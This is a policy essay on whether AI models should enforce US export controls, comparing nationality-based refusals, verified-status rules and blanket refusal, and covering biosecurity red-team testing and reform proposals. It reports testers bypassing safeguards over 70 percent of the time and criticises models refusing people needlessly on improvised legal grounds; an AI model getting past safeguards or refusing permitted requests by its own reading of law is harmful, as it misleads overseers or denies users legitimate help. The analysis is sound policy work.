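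Anthropic's document relies more on the model's judgement but is strict about the worst dangers. Askell and Carlsmith don't want Claude to give real help towards mass-casualty weapons even when the user probably has a legitimate reason, such as vaccine research, because the risk of helping the wrong person is too high. For those subjects, a user's unverified account of themselves makes no difference in either direction. Askell and Carlsmith also want Claude to respect operators' "reasonable product decisions" without asking for a justification. An engine maker's instruction to discuss blade design only with cleared staff seems to qualify.

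Askell and Carlsmith also say that firm rules are better than judgement when errors would be very harmful, when individual judgement may not be robust enough, or when a lack of firm commitments would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. Nationality restrictions easily meet the last two conditions, because a model can't judge citizenship well from a chat and users gain by hiding it. So although Anthropic generally prefers judgement, its reasoning supports a fixed rule here, written by someone who has checked the law.

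### Four positions

People who disagree about enforcement often disagree about which part of the work the model should do. There are four main possibilities.

| Position | What the model must do | What someone else must do |
|---|---|---|
| The model applies the law itself | Classify the information, establish the user's status and know the current rules | Very little |
| The model follows rules based on verified facts | Follow the instruction and ignore claims that contradict the verified status | The provider or operator checks documents and writes the rule |
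| The model ignores nationality | Recognise dangerous content and refuse it to everyone | The provider decides what is too dangerous |
| The model answers freely | Answer | The state finds and punishes offenders |

No author, company or agency discussed so far argues that models should apply export law on their own. OpenAI's clause on obeying the law comes closest, because it covers the model as well as the company. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal to mock the Thai king, for which it cited Thai law, shows how a model might apply a law itself.

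OpenAI's wider approach is closer to rules based on verified facts. The company writes in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it doesn't want models to pursue that goal autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command, even when some people might disagree with the result. The same division would suit export law, with the company responsible for compliance and the model following the company's instructions. Just Security recommends something similar for AI companies' own staff.

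Anthropic and OpenAI both ignore nationality for the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic's rule covers mass-casualty weapons, and OpenAI told its models not to give anyone detailed steps for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Nobody mentioned here argues that models should answer every question freely. OpenAI goes part of the way by accepting that a model can't avoid all knowledge with a possible bad use. It treated the resulting abuse as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior", to be handled by acting against the user's account. A developer that publishes a model's weights goes further in practice, because once people have downloaded the weights, there is no account to close and only the state can act.

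### The case for enforcement

The legal argument begins with strict civil liability. The provider is probably the exporter of its model's answers. If so, an agency can fine it for any answer that lacks a required licence, and usually no employee reads the answers first. Waiting for guidance doesn't remove the risk. Just Security argues that companies whose models can generate controlled information probably already have a duty to comply, whether or not they intended that ability.

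Users' statements about themselves add to the provider's legal risk. If someone types "I'm in Tehran" and the provider stores the message, an agency could argue, as OFAC did about BitGo's logs, that the provider had reason to know where the user was. On this view, a provider that trains its model to disregard such remarks is ignoring evidence it holds.

Legal liability gives the provider a good reason to act, but it doesn't justify leaving the decision to the model, because the provider is still liable when the model guesses wrong. The model should also treat remarks about location differently from remarks about nationality. If a user mentions being in Tehran, the model could withhold controlled details and explain why. If a user who asks for controlled information mentions only being Iranian, the model should direct them to a check of their legal status.

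The security argument is that a model could help a foreign weapons programme more than a stolen document would. Just Security describes a future model as an on-demand technical consultant that can improve designs, troubleshoot problems and fit its explanations to the person asking. Suppose a foreign engine bureau has drawings of a cooled blade, but its own castings crack after 40 hours. The drawings show the finished shape but not the failed attempts that led to it. A retired engineer who could find the fault would be expensive to hire and might go to the police. A model could work through the possible causes all night while helping a hundred other bureaus.

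A provider shouldn't rely for long on the chance that the advice is wrong, because models are improving quickly. A better reply is that a nationality rule wouldn't keep this help from the bureau, since anyone can ask on its behalf. If the danger is sustained help with troubleshooting military engines, the provider should restrict that help for everyone whose status it hasn't verified.

Supporters of enforcement can also point out that only the model can withhold the information at the moment of release. Customs officers can inspect a crate and consulates can refuse a visa, but no official could review a model's answer first, because the answer arrives in seconds and a licence can take a month or more. The answer is also given in private and cannot be taken back. According to Just Security, such an exchange leaves little forensic evidence that investigators could discover independently, unlike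 a shipment, an email or a meeting.

"Independently" is an important qualification, because the provider may have a complete record of the conversation, which is more than investigators usually get from a meeting in a hotel. But a record only helps afterwards, which may be too late for a fighter-engine design. So the argument does show that something has to check a sensitive answer before the user sees it, though a separate filter can do this as well as the model can.

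### The case against

The most obvious objection to a rule based on self-reported nationality is that users can evade it by not stating theirs. Supporters can answer that every safeguard can be evaded. Just Security cites research in which professional testers got past models' safety defences more than 70 percent of the time. But those testers were skilled, and repeated attempts can leave a pattern for the provider to notice, whereas anyone can leave out their nationality without a trace. The objection seems decisive against rules based on self-reports, but much weaker against rules based on verified status.

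Restricting American models could also hurt American companies without making anyone safer, because Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot face no comparable export restrictions, according to Just Security. Chinese laboratories release models that anyone can download, and the best are only months behind the leading American ones. A person in Tehran who gets a refusal from an American model can run one of these Chinese models instead.

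Under the EAR, BIS can loosen or remove a control when foreign suppliers offer something comparable, but it judges specific items case by case, and the procedure wasn't designed for models that produce new information in many fields. A provider can't loosen or remove a control itself. Whether a comparable model exists will also depend on the subject. A downloadable model may be as good as any at explaining film cooling and still be much worse at diagnosing a cracked casting. Somebody would have to test it on both, and the results could justify answering questions about film cooling while restricting those about cracked castings. If the Chinese model turned out to be just as good at both, the argument that the information is available elsewhere would count against refusing dangerous content to everyone as well as against nationality rules.

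The charge of discrimination is harder to assess, because the law distinguishes by nationality. When a company withholds 9E003 data from an Iranian citizen on a work visa, it is following a rule, just or not, that Congress and the agencies made and a court can review. No such rule justifies a model's refusal to give the same person a textbook explanation. A model's mistake could also affect more people. Honda Aircraft's misreading affected the people who saw its job postings, while one model may repeat an error with every Iranian who mentions being Iranian. OpenAI promised not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion". It probably didn't have export law in mind, but an improvised nationality rule applied across a whole service would closely resemble such exclusion.

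Laws also conflict. Suppose an Iranian researcher who has lived in Tokyo for years works for a Japanese company that offers an assistant built on an American model. The company may not need a licence under Japanese law to share its own controlled technology with her, because Japan's rules depend mainly on residence and foreign influence. If the technology came from the United States, the EAR also apply, and her citizenship may matter. Companies in Canada can face opposite demands from the US and Canadian governments, because Canada has long forbidden them to follow the US embargo in their trade with Cuba.

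International companies routinely handle conflicts between countries' laws, so these conflicts are no reason to give up on enforcement. But the companies' lawyers decide which rules govern each product, usually before launch. A model deciding this during a conversation may not have information about where the operator is incorporated or where the technology came from. Instructing it to obey the laws of the places where the developer and user are located doesn't settle which law to follow when they conflict.

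The last objection is about who should hold this power. Just Security calls protecting national security through export controls a fundamentally governmental function, and says current policy in effect delegates it to private companies without guidance. Such delegation is common. Banks screen customers against OFAC sanctions lists, and airlines check visas before boarding. But banks and airlines apply lists or rules that a government has published, and a customer they turn away can usually find an employee to complain to. A user whom a model refuses may have nobody to ask, and may get a different answer on another day.

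An explanation would help users who are refused by mistake. OpenAI required a model that omits something because of local law to say so in each reply, and to state what kind of information is missing and why. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be open about not helping, but they don't require it to give its reasons. OpenAI's rule is better for legal restrictions, because a green-card holder can't correct a mistake about her status unless she knows that her status was the reason for the refusal. She also needs somewhere to send the correction, which the provider has to supply.

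### Refusing dangerous content to everyone

A safeguard that ignores nationality avoids several of these problems. It needs no identity check, it treats an Iranian student the same as an American one, and users can't get around it by not disclosing their nationality. It suits subjects where a single mistake could be catastrophic.

The reason can be put as a rough calculation. Let *p* be the share of people asking a question who would use the answer to do serious harm, *H* the harm each of them would be expected to do with it, and *B* the benefit to each honest user. Refusing everyone is better when

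*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Suppose one in a million people who ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous means harm, and the harm would be ten million times the benefit to an honest researcher. The expected harm of answering is then about ten times the expected benefit, so the model should refuse everyone. Now suppose one in 100,000 people who ask about blade cooling means harm, and the harm would be a thousand times the benefit. The expected harm is then about a hundredth of the expected benefit, and the model should answer.

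Nationality barely matters in either case. If people from one country were ten times as likely to misuse the blade answer, the left side would rise to only 0.1*B*. If people from another were five times less likely to misuse the pathogen answer, the left side would still be about 2*B*. These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure *H* precisely. But nationality can change the result only when the two sides are already close, and a provider that finds them close could ask for better evidence than nationality.

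This approach blocks allies and citizens along with everyone else, so a British vaccine researcher gets the same refusal as a terrorist. Trusted-access programmes can restore the researcher's access, but they reintroduce identity checks for the people who apply.

The other drawback is legal, because a filter for dangerous content works the same way whoever the recipient is. The table shows what each approach does if the four users ask for unpublished data on a hot airliner blade under entry 9E003. The results hold if a model's answer counts as an export, every filter classifies the data correctly, and a model applying the law itself refuses only people who have said they are citizens of a restricted country.

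| Approach | Green-card holder | Munich student | Canadian in Toronto | Tehran user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the EAR require | No licence | Licence | No licence | Licence |
| Model applies the law to self-reports | Refused needlessly | Answered unlawfully | Answered | Answered unlawfully |
| Model follows verified status | Answered after a check | Refused | Answered after a check | Refused |
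| Model refuses only dangerous content | Answered | Answered unlawfully | Answered | Answered unlawfully |
| Model refuses all controlled data to everyone | Refused needlessly | Refused | Refused needlessly | Refused |
| Model answers freely | Answered | Answered unlawfully | Answered | Answered unlawfully |

A filter for dangerous content would let this request through, just as having no filter would, because a longer-lasting airliner blade isn't a weapon. Refusing all controlled data to everyone satisfies export law, and a public chat service might reasonably choose to do so, since few of its users need unpublished engine data. An engine maker couldn't, because its own engineers need the data. Relying on verified status is the only approach that gets all four right, and it does so only if the green-card holder and the Canadian agree to the check.

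### Export rules and biosecurity testing

Nationality rules can also hinder efforts to make models safer. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that this is happening in tests for biological weapons.

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know whether it could help someone make such a weapon. Testers ask it to design pathogen sequences and write matching laboratory protocols. They hold long conversations with it about weapon design and record how easily they can get past its safeguards. Many of the best specialists are foreign, and companies also bring in outside evaluators, including the British government's testing institute.

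The prompts, the model's answers and the final report may all contain controlled information. For example, the EAR cover unpublished knowledge of how to produce ricin, the Nipah virus or the 1918 influenza strain, and the ITAR cover agents modified for military use. If an American tester in Washington sends her results to a British colleague in California, the law may treat that as an export to the United Kingdom. Bloomfield and colleagues write that permission can take a month or more, while competition pushes companies to finish testing within weeks. A company can then delay the model's release, leave out foreign experts, or risk breaking the law.

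Their own account of the rules makes the problem look narrower than this. The EAR requires no licence for sharing certain biological technology with the 43 members of the Australia Group, an alliance against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. That covers many of the Canadian, British and European experts they have in mind. Both agencies can also issue multi-year permissions for named people, so a company that plans ahead may wait only once for each permanent employee.

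The ITAR are the bigger obstacle. They have exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia, but these exclude biological agents, so even an expert from a close ally needs authorisation. Outside specialists called in at short notice would be hardest to include. Bloomfield and colleagues don't identify a particular test that a company cancelled or weakened. Their best evidence that the problem is real is an October 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

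Even American testers face some uncertainty. The EAR forbid US persons to provide any service they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons, anywhere in the world. A tester who gets a model to describe such a weapon is trying to prevent one from being made, and Bloomfield and colleagues think the rule shouldn't apply. But BIS had not confirmed this when they wrote, so a cautious employee might avoid such tests.

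A model that enforced nationality rules itself would also make safety tests less reliable. Suppose it withheld dangerous details from a tester because she had mentioned being Canadian. She would record a safe refusal, although the model would have given the same details to someone who hadn't mentioned a nationality. The developer could then release a model that was more dangerous than it had appeared in testing. Testers need to see what a model will do for the most malicious users, who won't volunteer their nationality.

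Export law also does some good. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a company that may be liable for its model's answers has a stronger reason to test them carefully before release. Removing that liability altogether could remove this incentive too.

### Proposed reforms

The main proposals come from closely connected people. Khawam and Schnabel lead the Law Reform Institute, which also wrote the Just Security article, so agreement between the two articles isn't independent support.

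Agency guidance would be the quickest reform. For biosecurity testing, Bloomfield and colleagues want BIS and the State Department to explain which permissions apply, guarantee response times for licence applications, and confirm that genuine testing doesn't break the rule on assisting weapons programmes. For public models, the agencies could say who the exporter is and when a combination of published facts counts as new information. They should also say what a provider must do when a user mentions a nationality. Stating that an unverified remark about citizenship doesn't by itself require a refusal would remove much of the legal excuse for improvised rules.

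An agency can change its guidance, and the June order showed how suddenly BIS can act. But published guidance at least applies to every provider, and users can read it too.

Enforcement would be more practical if it gave priority to the most sensitive fields and set looser expectations for ordinary dual-use items. Just Security proposes this and also recommends that the government take account of what foreign models can already do. Providers could then use their best filters and reviewers where mistakes matter most. They would also have fewer false alarms, since a filter for guided missiles flags fewer students than one for the whole Commerce Control List.

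Even if BIS announced that it would mainly enforce the rules on missiles and advanced chips, an unlicensed answer about airliner blades would still be a violation, and a later administration could pursue it. Providers would therefore have good reason to keep refusing such questions. To persuade providers to answer, the agencies would have to write the lower expectations into the regulations or promise not to penalise providers that meet them.

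Such a promise leads to protection from liability. Just Security doesn't go that far, and asks only for incentives for providers that build strong internal controls. Bloomfield and colleagues propose narrow exceptions for safety testing, so that approved organisations could work with foreign specialists without a separate licence each time. The conditions might include:

- limiting the exception to specialists from low-risk countries;
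- screening staff and following biosecurity protocols;
- keeping records for the government to review;
- periodic audits.

This seems a good trade-off. Few people are involved, their employer already knows who they are, and the public benefits from better testing. Limiting it to certain countries means the rule still depends on nationality, but employers can check that using passports and personnel files, and specialists from other countries could still apply for a licence.

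A broader and more ambitious protection would cover any provider that takes reasonable steps to keep controlled information from people who are not allowed to have it. This would correct the imbalance in penalties that encourages over-compliance. A provider could answer ordinary technical questions without fearing that one mistake in millions of answers would be expensive.

The protection's effect would then depend on what counts as reasonable. If agencies rewarded providers for refusing more people, or accepted a model's guess about nationality as a precaution, providers would rely on the guess because it is cheap. It would be better to require providers to test the model's answers in the priority fields, verify status before releasing controlled data, and act quickly on known failures. A provider that knowingly supplied a weapons programme should lose the protection.

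Providers should also have to measure their needless refusals, using something like the paired test in the previous section, and give users a way to challenge a refusal. Regulators usually ask only about information that got out. If they also asked about users like the green-card holder, providers would have a reason to treat refusing her as a compliance failure and fix it.
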